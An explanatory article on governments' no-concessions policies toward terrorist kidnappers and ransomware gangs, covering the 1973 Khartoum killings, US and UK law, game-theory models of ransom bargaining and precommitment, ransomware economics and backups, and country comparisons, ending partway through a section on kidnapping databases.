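# No-concessions policies toward kidnappers and ransomware extortion

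## What it means to refuse all concessions, and who does it

A no-concessions policy is a standing refusal to give hostage-takers or extortionists what they demand, whether money, prisoners or a change of policy. The United States and the United Kingdom have followed such a policy toward terrorist kidnappers for decades. More recently, some governments have forbidden public bodies to pay ransomware gangs, which lock an organization's data and sell back access. In both cases, governments try to rule out payment before anyone demands it, because attackers who expect to earn nothing should have less reason to attack. This is a form of precommitment, or self-binding, which means removing or penalizing one's own later option to give in so that others expect refusal.

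A ransom is the payment a captor demands for a release, and "concession" is a broader term. The White House's *Directive on United States Nationals Taken Hostage Abroad and Personnel Recovery Efforts* (2015), which President Barack Obama issued and which is still in force, uses it to cover ransom, prisoner releases, policy changes and "other acts of concession". The directive allows American officials to communicate with captors, directly or through intermediaries, and to help a family do the same, so the slogan about never negotiating with terrorists overstates the policy. It defines hostage-taking as unlawfully abducting or holding someone in order to compel a third party to act, or to refrain from acting, as a condition of release.

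### Khartoum, March 1973

The United States at first accepted concessions to kidnappers. When guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the American ambassador, Charles Burke Elbrick, in September 1969, Washington held that the host country had a duty to protect diplomats and should do whatever would free him. Brazil traded 15 prisoners for him. Guatemala, the Dominican Republic, Haiti and Mexico later made similar trades with tacit American approval, as the terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins recounts in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), a RAND Corporation study.

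Attitudes hardened as the kidnappings multiplied. In 1971, after guerrillas in Turkey seized four American airmen and asked for $400,000, US officials told the Turkish government that they would not pay or press Turkey to pay. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, later adopted a rule of no negotiations, no deals and no concessions. *Assassination in Khartoum* (1994), a *Middle East Quarterly* review of David Korn's book of that name, says that he did so without debate or a public announcement, and that the secretary of state, William Rogers, refused to endorse it.

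On the evening of March 1, 1973, eight members of Black September stormed the Saudi embassy in Khartoum, where a farewell reception for George Curtis Moore, the second-ranking American diplomat in Sudan, was ending. The Palestinian group had killed 11 Israeli athletes during the Munich Olympics the year before. The gunmen took Moore, Ambassador Cleo Noel, the Belgian chargé d'affaires Guy Eid, and a Saudi and a Jordanian diplomat. They demanded that Jordan free one of the group's leaders and 16 of his followers, that Israel free other prisoners, and that the United States free Sirhan Sirhan, the assassin of Senator Robert Kennedy.

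The next day, a reporter asked President Richard Nixon about the Sirhan demand. Nixon said of giving in to blackmail, "we cannot do so and we will not do so" (*The President's News Conference*, 1973). He added that a senior State Department official was already on his way for discussions. At nine that evening, Khartoum time, the gunmen led the two Americans and Eid to the embassy basement and shot them. The gunmen surrendered 34 hours later and released the other hostages unharmed.

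Whether Nixon's words caused the deaths remains in dispute. The CIA's *The Seizure of the Saudi Arabian Embassy in Khartoum* (1973), a secret study from that June, supplies evidence for both views. The gunmen extended their deadline three times and killed only after radio news convinced them that Washington had refused and a coded message arrived from their headquarters. But the agency also concluded that the planners had never expected Jordan, Israel or the United States to comply. They wanted to strike at American peace efforts in the Middle East, win back Libyan funding, and make their threats believable again after a failed operation in Bangkok. Still, the analysts thought the team could have freed the hostages if someone had met the demands. In ADST's oral history *The Terrorist Attack on the Saudi Embassy* (2013), Robert Fritts, the diplomat who replaced Moore, said that nobody has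 proof either way, but he believed the hostages "were doomed at the outset".

If the CIA and Fritts are right, Khartoum is weak evidence about the harm refusing causes, because these captors had much to gain from the killings themselves. Refusing to pay does not reduce side benefits, meaning anything an attacker gains without being paid, such as publicity, fear or standing with a patron.

The episode nonetheless established the policy. At a State Department lunch on March 6, officials spoke of the need to "cut the reward to zero", and Nixon said terrorists had to know in advance that the United States would take a hard line, as his press secretary Ziegler recorded in *Memorandum for the President's Files* (1973). Jenkins stresses how little deliberation there was. An answer to a question about one prisoner became a general rule before anyone had compared it with the alternatives.

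### Whom the American and British rules bind

The American policy binds only the government. Families and employers had long paid ransoms in kidnappings inside the United States, often with help from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and the government treated the abduction of business executives abroad in much the same way. In its 2006 manual, which Jenkins quotes, the State Department strongly urged companies and citizens not to pay. Those who paid would do so without the government's approval or cooperation, but the manual did not forbid payment.

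A separate federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give money or other "material support" to a group that the government has designated a foreign terrorist organization, with no exception for ransom. While the Islamic State of Iraq and Syria (ISIS) was holding American hostages in Syria, officials warned at least two families that they could be prosecuted. After ISIS beheaded hostages on video, Obama ordered the review that produced the 2015 directive, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Hostage Policy* (2015) describes. In a statement that year, the Department of Justice pointed out that it had never used the material-support law to prosecute a hostage's family or friends for paying. Some newspapers reported this as a change of policy, although it only confirmed existing practice. Paying a designated group is still a crime, so families that do so depend on prosecutors choosing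 not to charge them.

The government's own refusal also has limits. The political scientist Danielle Gilbert, in *'No Concessions'?* (2019), identified four situations in which the United States does bargain, or lets others do so:

- **A state holds the captive.** The 2015 directive does not apply once a foreign government confirms that it has detained an American. The Obama administration traded prisoners and political concessions with Iran for the journalist Jason Rezaian and others.
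- **The captive is a soldier.** In 2014 the United States exchanged five Taliban prisoners for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl. Jenkins defended the distinction in RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), on the grounds that enemies at war have always exchanged prisoners and that a swap does not finance the other side.
- **Someone else pays.** The FBI reportedly helped the family of Warren Weinstein, an American hostage of al-Qaeda, to send a ransom through a Pakistani middleman.
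- **The captors are not designated terrorists.** Americans routinely and lawfully pay criminal gangs and other armed groups, often with the support of specialized insurance.

Gilbert concludes that the policy amounts to refusing to give government money to a designated terrorist organization for the return of a civilian. That is narrower than the directive, which rules out government concessions to any individual or group holding an American hostage, but it fairly describes much of the practice. The government has also broken its own rule outright at least once, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s in the hope of freeing Americans held in Lebanon.

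A no-concessions policy is credible to the extent that the extortionist believes the refusal will hold when the harm is real. But a kidnapper may fully believe that the US government will refuse and still expect money from an employer, a family or a friendly government.

Britain is stricter with private payers. Its Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to hand over money, including a family's ransom, while knowing or having reasonable cause to suspect that it will serve terrorism. In 2015 Parliament also made it an offence for an insurer to reimburse a ransom that it knows or has reason to suspect went to terrorists. Policies that cover kidnapping by ordinary criminals remain lawful, so the law is narrower than the ban on selling kidnap insurance that Jenkins describes. Neither country has gone as far as Italy and Colombia, which at times outlawed all ransom payments.

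### Public pledges and reported payments

Britain and the United States have also tried to get other governments to refuse concessions, since kidnappers can still profit from hostages whose governments pay. At a summit in Northern Ireland in June 2013, the leaders of the G8, a group of large economies that then included France, Germany, Italy and Russia, rejected the payment of ransoms to terrorists. In January 2014 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2133, which called on all states to prevent terrorists from benefiting from ransoms or political concessions but created no penalty for governments that paid.

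Reports of payments continued. During 2013 and 2014 ISIS captured around 20 Western hostages in Syria, and every government involved except the British and American ones paid, according to the security researcher Rachel Briggs in *'We do not negotiate with terrorists'* (2022). France, which had voted for the resolution, and Spain were among the countries that reportedly paid millions of euros. European governments all deny paying, but there is "plenty of evidence" that they do, writes the former diplomat John Campbell in *The U.S. Government Will Not Pay Ransom*. The evidence comes mostly from journalists, negotiators and former hostages, so individual sums are uncertain. Comparing countries is also harder because researchers can't rely on stated policies to identify which governments pay.

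### How ransomware extortion works

A ransomware attack usually begins with a stolen password, a deceptive email or an unpatched software flaw. The intruders then move from machine to machine, looking for the accounts that control the network and for backups, which they delete if they can. Next they run a program that encrypts the victim's files so that only someone with the right key can read them. Typically the program encrypts the files with one key, then encrypts that key with a public key, and the attackers keep the matching private key. If they have done this competently, the victim cannot recover the files by examining the infected computers.

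A note on the screen tells the victim how to make contact and by when. The two sides then bargain, often on a chat page the gang runs. A victim who pays, normally in cryptocurrency, usually receives a program that unlocks the data.

Organizations with good backups could once ignore a ransom demand and rebuild their systems. In late 2019 the gang behind the Maze ransomware began publishing the files of victims who would not pay, and others soon copied the method. This practice, known as double extortion, combines locking the data with threatening to release a stolen copy, and backups can't prevent the release.

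A ransomware victim faces a choice like that of a hostage's family. Paying may avert an immediate harm, but much of the harm it causes falls on strangers, because it funds the next attack and shows that attacks succeed. Neither the victim nor the family can sue if the criminals break the bargain, so both must rely on the criminals' interest in a reputation for keeping their word.

The comparison between kidnapping and ransomware has limits. A kidnapper who releases a hostage gives up that leverage, while a gang that promises to delete stolen files can keep a copy and make a new demand. However, a company can prepare backups of its data, and a family cannot replace a person.

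### What refusal is for

Deterrence is the usual justification for refusing concessions, but it was not the original one. In the early 1970s, Jenkins argues, Washington mainly wanted to stop host governments from leaving the United States to deal with the kidnappers. Washington also wanted to look strong. Secretary of State Rogers slammed his fist into his palm as he said in private that the country needed a "masculine policy" on terrorism.

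Other aims have outlasted that period, including denying attackers funds. The captors of the journalist James Foley reportedly asked for $132 million, which Jenkins noted in RAND's commentary was more than 200 times what the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost al-Qaeda. That figure may exaggerate the stakes, since Gilbert suggests that ISIS could have set the demand impossibly high on purpose. ISIS collected tens of millions of dollars in ransoms from Europeans, which Briggs estimates was 3 to 5 percent of its income in the period. The same money could matter far more to a group without oil fields or a population to tax. Allowing private parties to pay also conflicts with this aim, because a ransom buys the same weapons whether a family or a government pays it.

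Refusal also protects the courts, because a state that frees convicted prisoners on demand undoes its own verdicts and may release dangerous people. It also prevents hostage-takers from forcing changes in foreign policy, which elected officials should decide. These two aims matter less for ransomware, where attackers nearly always demand money, but the case for denying them funds applies in full.

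A government could therefore reasonably refuse to pay even if refusal deterred nobody. It would still have to weigh those aims against the harm to the people whom attackers seize anyway, so two separate questions need answers. The first is how much the policy reduces the number of attacks compared with what would have happened without it, which is its deterrence effect. Counting kidnappings cannot answer this, because terrorists have seized Americans on hundreds of occasions since 1973 but might have seized more without the policy.

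The other question is how much extra harm refusal brings to those who are attacked anyway. A policy can succeed on one measure and fail on the other. Suppose that refusal cut kidnappings from 100 to 80 but raised the share of captives who die from 10 percent to 25 percent. Deaths would double, from 10 to 20. The people spared from kidnapping would never learn that the policy had helped them, while the families of the dead would know what their government had refused to do.

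## Theory: when a promise never to pay should stop hostage-taking

An attacker who wants a profit goes ahead when the expected takings exceed the cost. Let p be the payment rate, meaning the share of attacked victims who pay, R the ransom, b the side benefit, and c the attacker's cost, including the risk of punishment. An attack is then worthwhile if

pR + b > c

Suppose a kidnapper collects $400,000 from each victim who pays, spends $60,000 on each attempt and gains nothing else. The kidnapper breaks even when 15 percent of victims pay, because 15 percent of $400,000 is $60,000. If fewer pay, the kidnapper should stop. A side benefit worth $30,000 per attempt, perhaps in publicity, would lower the break-even rate to 7.5 percent. If the side benefit is worth $70,000, each attempt is profitable even if nobody pays, so refusing to pay won't deter the kidnapper. The Khartoum gunmen were in that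 position if the CIA was right about their motives.

The payment rate can therefore fall a long way without deterring this kidnapper, who would still make a profit of 60 per attempt if it dropped from 60 to 30 percent. Because kidnappers have different costs, attacks should decline gradually as the payment rate falls. A kidnapper whose attempts cost 100 would quit at 25 percent, while one whose attempts cost 20 would continue until the rate fell to 5 percent.

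Attackers' decisions depend on p, the rate at which they expect anyone to pay. If a government never pays but families and employers pay in 20 percent of cases, p is 20 percent, which is enough for this kidnapper to keep taking hostages.

### Bargaining over a ransom

The threshold model takes the ransom as given, but kidnappers choose what to demand. The economist Reinhard Selten, in *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976), worked out what they should ask for and when a family should pay it. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate the game, which runs as follows:

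1. The kidnapper decides whether to seize a hostage and, if so, demands a ransom D.
2. The family offers an amount C, somewhere between zero and D.
3. With probability a(1 − C/D), the kidnapper kills the hostage in anger at the offer. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the chance of this if the family offers nothing.
4. Otherwise the kidnapper calmly chooses between releasing the hostage for C and killing the hostage anyway.
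5. The police catch the kidnapper with probability q. If the hostage went free, the family gets its money back.

The family loses w if the hostage dies. One solves the game by working backward from the last decision, since each side can foresee what the other will do next.

A calm kidnapper always releases the hostage, because killing brings in no money and is punished at least as severely as kidnapping alone. The family therefore only has to fear that the kidnapper will kill in anger.

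Now consider the family's offer. Raising it by one unit lowers the chance of death by a/D. Each death avoided saves the family w, less the ransom it then has to pay. If the family is already offering nearly all of D, the hostage is almost certain to live, so the last unit costs 1 − q, which is the chance that the police fail to recover it. The family pays in full as long as the last unit is worth its cost:

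(a/D)(w − (1 − q)D) ≥ 1 − q

Solving for D gives the largest demand that the family will meet in full, which is also the kidnapper's best demand:

D* = aw / ((1 + a)(1 − q))

With a = 0.5, w = 900 and q = 0.25, that comes to 450 divided by 1.125, or 400. The kidnapper does worse by asking for more, because the family's best offer then shrinks and the risk of an angry killing grows:

| Demand | Family's best offer | Chance the hostage dies | Ransom the kidnapper can expect to keep | Family's expected loss |
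|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0% | 150 | 150 |
| 400 | 400 | 0% | 300 | 300 |
| 800 | 200 | 37.5% | 94 | 431 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 450 |

The kidnapper goes ahead if aw/(1 + a) exceeds qX, where X is the punishment for being caught after releasing the hostage. In the example, aw/(1 + a) is 300 and q is a quarter, so a punishment equivalent to losing more than 1,200 would deter the kidnapping.

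If a is zero, the best demand is zero, because a family has no reason to pay a kidnapper who is certain never to kill. A kidnapper therefore profits from a reputation for irrational violence. Iqbal and colleagues also point out that better policing raises the ransom, since families pay more readily when they may get the money back. Raising q from 0.25 to 0.5 lifts the best demand from 400 to 600. Better policing still deters kidnapping, because the kidnapper expects to keep 300 either way but runs twice the risk of punishment.

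In their own extension, the chance of capture depends on whether the hostage lives. Release remains the kidnapper's best choice if the police are at least as likely to catch kidnappers who kill their hostages as those who release them. If the police are more likely to catch those who release them, killing can become the rational choice.

So far, no one in the game has promised to refuse payment. Suppose a law or pledge now fixes the family's offer at zero. A kidnapper who believes this expects no ransom and some chance of prison, and so doesn't take a hostage. If the kidnapper doesn't believe it and takes one anyway, the hostage dies with probability a, here 50 percent, and the family's expected loss rises from 300 to 450.

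By these figures, refusing to pay makes each kidnapping one and a half times as bad for the family, so a family at risk is better off giving up the option to pay only if doing so prevents more than a third of kidnappings. If only deaths are counted, refusal has to prevent every kidnapping to avoid adding any, because payment always frees the hostage in this game. The comparison is less lopsided in practice, since captors sometimes kill after taking the money and families sometimes misjudge what to offer.

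The game also shows why such promises are hard to keep. Once the kidnapper has struck, deterrence has failed, and paying saves the family 150.

### Why a government may break its pledge

In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating. In their game, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, such as guards and barriers. More protection makes an attempt more likely to fail before anyone is taken hostage. The terrorists then decide whether to attack. If they take hostages, the government either concedes or refuses.

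A pledge never to negotiate works in this game under four conditions, which Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, set out:

- The terrorists believe the pledge.
- The government knows beforehand what refusing will cost, whoever the hostages turn out to be.
- The terrorists gain only if they win concessions.
- The government spends enough on protection to stop attempts from succeeding.

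Sandler and Arce consider all of these conditions doubtful in practice. The condition about gains is the case b = 0 in the threshold model, and it fails for groups that value publicity or martyrdom. The condition about protection is odd if read literally, since a government that stopped every attempt would have no hostages to bargain over and no need for a pledge. Partial protection still helps. If half of all attempts fail, a kidnapper who broke even at a payment rate of 15 percent now needs 30 percent, so a less than perfect refusal may be enough to deter him.

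A pledge never to concede can fail because the government makes it before knowing who the hostage will be. Suppose conceding would mean a loss of 500 for the government, counting both the concession and the damage to its reputation. Refusing means a loss of only 200 when the hostage is an ordinary traveler, so the government holds out. Then terrorists seize a busload of children or a senior official, and the loss from refusing rises to 2,000. The government now regrets the pledge and concedes. Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when whoever chose it has good reason to abandon it later.

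Terrorists can foresee this too. Suppose the government refuses nine times out of ten but concedes 1,000 for the one hostage it can't bear to lose. Terrorists who choose targets at random can expect 100 from each attempt, well above a cost of 60. They do better still if they can identify the valuable hostages in advance. A government that almost always refuses can therefore still be worth attacking.

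Sandler and Arce give two examples of governments that broke, or were ready to break, a pledge to make no concessions. The Reagan administration sold arms to Iran, and Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom gunmen took hostage at Maalot in May 1974.

Reputation gives a government some reason to hold firm, because conceding today makes its pledge less believable tomorrow. Lapan and Sandler studied this effect in a version of their game with several rounds. A family that expects to face only one kidnapping has no such reputation to protect, and a leader close to leaving office may care less about the government's reputation than a successor would. Sandler and Arce conclude that only an outside restraint, such as a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for conceding, would take away a government's ability to go back on its word.

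In a later model by Lapan and Sandler, from 1993, the government doesn't know how strong a terrorist group is and has to judge from the scale of its first attacks. The government does better by giving in if those attacks pass a certain level than by never giving in, even though it will sometimes mistake a weak group for a strong one. But the model includes only one group, so it doesn't account for how giving in might encourage others.

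### The harm one payment does to later victims

That encouragement is the main argument for taking the decision away from individual victims. In the worked example, a family that pays 400 reduces its own expected loss by 150 but encourages further kidnappings. The payment may also weaken the pledges of people who intend to refuse, because kidnappers who have just seen one target give in are less likely to believe the next target's pledge.

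*Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) cites an estimate by Patrick Brandt and Todd Sandler that each concession leads to two or three more abductions. If each of those cost another family 300, as in the example, other families would lose 600 to 900 so that one family could gain 150. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality.

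Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) later reached a similar conclusion in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group. For 1978 to 2013, the range was 26 to 57 percent.

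These figures come from patterns in recorded incidents, and governments did not make concessions at random. Kidnappers may win concessions most often where kidnapping is growing for other reasons, such as the collapse of the local police, in which case the estimates would overstate the harm a payment does. Even so, the harm to strangers could be much smaller than estimated and still exceed the payer's gain. With the example's numbers, one additional kidnapping for every two payments would cancel that gain.

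No family can solve this problem by refusing on its own. If kidnappers expect 60 percent of a thousand families to pay, one family's decision to refuse changes that figure by at most a tenth of a percentage point. All thousand families might prefer that nobody paid and kidnapping was rare, but each would still pay once its own child was missing. A law that binds every family can change the kidnappers' expectations by much more.

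In the threshold model, a ban that is only partly obeyed can be worse than no ban. If attackers break even when 15 percent of victims pay, a law that cuts the payment rate from 60 to 30 percent leaves attacks profitable. Many victims then suffer the harm that follows from refusing to pay, and no attackers are deterred.

Refusing to pay can also divert attacks to other victims. Sandler and Arce describe this effect for spending on protection. A country that guards its territory heavily may send terrorists to a less guarded one, and countries can waste money competing to be the harder target. Refusal should work similarly where attackers can choose among victims, shifting attacks to those who pay without reducing the total. This diversion strengthens the case for binding everyone, because a country that refuses alone may credit deterrence for a fall in attacks when they have moved to its neighbors.

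Walter Block and Patrick Tinsley, as Detotto and colleagues report, object that laws against paying punish the victim instead of the criminal. They accept that such laws may reduce the harm to others, but still find them hard to justify. The two sides could agree on every number in the example and still disagree about whether a state may stop a mother from paying her son's ransom in order to protect people nobody can yet identify.

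Restrictions on payment might also change how long captivity lasts. In the model of Detotto and colleagues, the sum a family can offer grows day by day as it sells property and becomes more desperate. The kidnapper waits as long as the next day's increase outweighs the cost of guarding the hostage and the risk that the hostage escapes or dies or the police arrive. A lower opening offer lengthens the wait, while slower growth in the offer usually shortens it. A law that makes it harder to raise money could both lower the opening offer and slow its growth, so theory alone doesn't predict whether captivity would become longer or shorter.

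### Making the refusal binding

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain by giving up an option, because in a negotiation "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

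Protection against extortion works the same way, by making the victim unable or unavailable to negotiate. A time lock on a bank vault protects the clerk, since there is no point in threatening someone who can't open the door. For kidnapping, Schelling suggested a law, which he called "perhaps impractical", under which the authorities would immediately confine the victim's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper would have nobody to bargain with. An asset freeze is a less drastic measure with the same aim, in which a court blocks the family's property so that they can't raise a ransom.

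Schelling also explained how commitments can fail, and much of his explanation applies to governments that refuse concessions. The opponent has to know about the commitment before making a threat, because a refusal adopted after the ransom demand comes too late to deter it. A commitment that rests on reputation also needs publicity, because a secret payment doesn't damage the payer's reputation.

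He thought a principle was a firmer commitment than a number, because any number invites haggling over a slightly higher one. That may be why governments say "no concessions" rather than "no more than $50,000". His argument also suggests that Washington's exceptions for soldiers and for people detained by foreign states weaken its commitment, because each gives future officials a way to describe a concession as something else.

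Someone else may also be able to release the victim from the commitment. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A law against paying ransom has the same weakness if prosecutors can decline to enforce it. The Justice Department has said that it has never charged a hostage's family, and a kidnapper who knows this has good reason to expect that prosecutors won't enforce the law.

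The penalty must also be very large. Suppose the kidnapping game includes a law that penalizes a paying family by 90 on average, allowing for the chance that the authorities never find out. The family is now willing to pay a little less, so the kidnapper reduces the demand from 400 to 360 and still gets paid. The family's expected loss from offering nothing is 450, so some ransom remains worth paying unless the average penalty reaches that amount, which is half of what the family would lose if the hostage died. Few legislatures would impose that on grieving parents. A sufficient fine is easier to imagine for a company that stands to lose money and data.

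Kidnappers can also bind themselves. A kidnapper who has publicly sworn to kill the hostage at the deadline has given up the option to settle for less, much as the government has given up the option to pay. Schelling noted that when both sides commit to incompatible positions, they get the outcome neither wanted, which in this case is the hostage's death.

### Ransomware, backups and failed recovery

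Ransomware fits these models better than kidnapping in some respects, because the attackers usually want only money and the loss is easier to price. Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, put computer files in the place of the hostage in Selten's game. The value w becomes the most that the victim would pay to recover the files. They added a cost, G, for the work of dealing with a victim and restoring the data. The criminal then attacks only if

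w > (qX + (1 − q)G)(1 + a)/a

Police seldom catch ransomware criminals, so suppose q is zero. With a = 0.5 and G = 20, an attack is profitable if the files are worth more than 60 to the victim. A victim with a recent backup loses almost nothing when the files disappear, so w is close to zero and the attack is unprofitable.

A backup thus lets a victim refuse to pay without suffering for it. It reduces what the victim loses by refusing, while a ban only adds a penalty for paying. A company that can restore its systems by the next morning also doesn't need the resolve to keep a pledge it might regret.

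Criminals need victims to believe that payment works. A 20 percent chance that files will stay unreadable after payment lowers the most profitable ransom by 20 percent. Deliberate cheating is worse for the criminals as a group. Returning files takes effort, so a gang that never expected to attack again would take the money and leave. Victims who foresaw this would pay nothing, and the business would collapse. Cartwright and colleagues argue that a gang with many victims avoids this by building a reputation for returning files. The most profitable reputation combines a high risk for those who refuse with reliable recovery for those who pay. Cartwright and colleagues note that publicity helps such gangs, and quote an FBI agent as saying in 2015 that "we often advise people to just pay the ransom".

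In the basic game, the attacker knows exactly what the files are worth, so every victim pays and recovers them. Cartwright and colleagues also considered an attacker who can't tell two kinds of victim apart. Suppose the files are worth 900 to some victims and 225 to others, with a = 0.5 and q = 0. The attacker can demand 75, which everyone will pay, or 300, which only the first kind will pay. The higher demand earns more if over a quarter of victims are of the first kind, but the others then lose their files. Some victims therefore refuse only because the demand is too high, and an attacker who learned to tell the two kinds apart would face fewer refusals.

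Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*, made both sides uncertain. The victim doesn't know whether the attacker is a genuine extortionist, who restores files after payment, or a fake one, who never does. The victim can abandon the files, pay, try to crack the encryption or turn to a backup, but cracking and backups may fail. They found that whether having a backup is an advantage depends on what it costs.

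That cost matters for policy because one organization's backup also protects others. Attackers who can't see which victims have backups must judge by the average victim, so each additional backup lowers the amount they expect to collect from any target. The organization that pays for the backup receives only a small part of this benefit, so it is likely to spend too little on backups. Cartwright and colleagues conclude that such spillovers justify intervention by governments or others.

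These models describe attacks that only lock data. In double extortion, the gang also threatens to publish stolen files. Suppose that 600 of the victim's 900 loss comes from losing access and 300 from publication. A perfect backup removes the 600 and cuts the gang's best ransom from 300 to 100, but with G = 20 the attack is still profitable. However, the gang may keep its copy of the files even after being paid, and that doubt lowers what victims will pay to prevent publication, just as unreliable decryption lowers what they will pay for a key.

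Insurance can raise or lower the ransom. If an insurer reimburses half of any payment, the victim will tolerate a demand twice as large, so the best ransom in the example rises from 300 to 600. If the insurer instead covers recovery work, halving the loss from refusing, the best ransom falls to 150. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, a study that combines game theory with interviews of 65 professionals, likewise identifies ways insurance may encourage payment and ways it may discourage it.

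In *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, Galinkin (2021) estimated how few victims would have to pay before ransomware stopped being profitable. He applied the threshold model, without a side benefit, to figures from the time. He put the cost of an attack at $4,200, with $3,000 for the ransomware, $400 for access to compromised machines and $800 for the program that installs it. Average payments ran from about $170,000 to $312,000, and 54 percent of attacks encrypted data. On those numbers, attacks remained profitable until the share of successfully attacked victims who paid fell to between 2.5 and 4.6 percent. One survey had put the actual share at 56 percent.

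Galinkin expected criminals to give up well before that point. He calculated that if the payment rate halved, the expected profit from a single attack would be roughly $22,000 to $43,000, which he compared with a software engineer's pay in Europe. But a gang can carry out many attacks in a year.

The cost estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. It omits the criminals' own labor, money laundering and the risk of arrest. If an attack cost ten times as much, the break-even rates would be about 25 to 46 percent, which a ban or wide adoption of backups might plausibly reach. Galinkin favored off-site backups, with government incentives to adopt them, over other ways of reducing attackers' profit.

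## Comparing countries: are citizens of refusing states kidnapped less often?

Case histories and counts of victims by nationality give little support to the claim that kidnappers avoid citizens of countries that refuse to pay ransoms. In theory, kidnappers who want ransoms should prefer captives whose governments pay, and American officials have claimed that they do. In a 2012 speech in London, David Cohen, the US Treasury's undersecretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, said that hostage-takers seemed to avoid Americans and Britons, almost certainly because they knew they would not get a ransom. Statistical studies give more support to a related claim, that concessions lead to further kidnappings.

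### Brazil, Uruguay and Turkey

In 1972 the State Department asked RAND for help with hostage negotiations, and Jenkins and his colleagues studied past incidents in nine countries, most of them in Latin America. Brazil was their clearest example of concessions followed by more kidnappings. Five months after the government traded 15 prisoners for Ambassador Elbrick, guerrillas seized the Japanese consul general in São Paulo. They took the West German ambassador in June 1970 and the Swiss ambassador in December. The government gave in each time, freeing 40 prisoners for the German and 70 for the Swiss. Guerrillas also tried to kidnap others, including the American consul general in Porto Alegre.

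Yet the kidnappings in Brazil stopped without the government ever refusing a demand. After each exchange, it cracked down on the groups responsible, and according to Jenkins, the guerrillas lost the war. Police reportedly arrested 8,000 people around the time of the Swiss ambassador's kidnapping, interrogators commonly used torture, and the government restored the death penalty.

In July 1970 the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group in Uruguay, kidnapped the American police adviser Dan Mitrione and the Brazilian consul general. A week later they kidnapped an American agricultural adviser. They demanded the release of 150 prisoners. The government feared that releasing them would provoke a military coup, so it refused and launched a manhunt, and the Tupamaros killed Mitrione. The government had let a hostage die rather than give in, but this did not deter the Tupamaros from kidnapping the British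 ambassador in January 1971.

Uruguay is still a poor test of refusal. The Tupamaros took their first three foreign hostages before they could know how the government would respond. They also benefited from kidnapping in other ways, for example by making captured politicians reveal corruption that the group could publicize. Someone reportedly paid secret ransoms for both the Brazilian consul and the British ambassador, so the payment rate was not zero. The kidnappings ended by mid-1972, after the security forces crushed the group with mass arrests, torture and death squads.

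Turkey also refused to make concessions. The guerrillas who seized four American airmen in 1971 freed them and fled when they thought the authorities were closing in. Other kidnappers in Turkey murdered their hostages, and some hostages died in rescue attempts. A massive crackdown ended the kidnappings there too.

RAND researchers reported in 1975 that they had found no persuasive evidence that refusing concessions deterred kidnappers. Kidnappings had declined both in countries that gave in and in countries that refused, and all of those countries had destroyed the groups responsible. Jenkins recalls "frank exchanges" over this finding with Kissinger, by then secretary of state.

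The case histories explain why kidnapping ended better than they show how much of it a different policy would have prevented. If Brazil's government had refused to trade for Elbrick, the police might have needed just as long to break the guerrillas, but the guerrillas might have taken one or two diplomats in that time instead of four. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. Refusing would have avoided any kidnapping that a concession causes, but a promise never to release prisoners deters kidnappers only if they believe it, whereas they can see that a government has released 40.

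Evidence from Lebanon in the 1980s supports both halves of Jenkins's view. By 1985 kidnappers there had taken 36 Americans, 15 French citizens and 11 Britons, although Washington had publicly refused concessions for 12 years. When the Reagan administration then secretly sold arms to Iran, the kidnappers released Americans one at a time and seized others to replace them.

The best evidence that policing deters kidnapping comes from inside the United States, where families have routinely paid ransoms. Kidnapping by criminal gangs was fairly common there in the 1920s and early 1930s. After the kidnapping and death of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's infant son, Congress made it a federal crime to take a victim across state lines, and penalties became much harsher. The FBI let families pay and used their contacts with kidnappers to gather information. The share of kidnappers it caught approached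 100 percent, and professional criminals gave up kidnapping as too risky. In the threshold model, the payment rate stayed high, but the risk to the attacker rose until even a guaranteed ransom was not worth it.

That remedy requires a state that controls its territory, and Mali and Syria have not controlled the areas where jihadists held Western hostages. Killing kidnappers may not be an adequate substitute. Brandt and colleagues found that terrorist casualties generally did not reduce later kidnappings, which they attributed to the predominance of religious fundamentalist groups. However, a group can survive losing fighters, and the Latin American governments went further by destroying whole organizations.

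Officials could easily have credited their refusal to make concessions with results that came from policing and better security. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life-and-Death Dramas* reports that terrorists took over fewer embassies after governments fortified them, but governments also became less willing to meet demands in the same years. The drop in embassy takeovers and the fall in Latin American kidnappings strengthened the belief that the no-concessions policy worked.

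### Counting victims by nationality

Larger comparisons rely on databases that researchers compile mainly from news reports. The Global Terrorism Database, maintained at the University of Maryland, draws entirely on public material, according to START's *Using GTD*. It lists more than 11,000 kidnappings by political groups between 1970 and 2016, but many others went unreported, as The Monkey Cage's *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive* (2018) points out. Most of the victims were locals.

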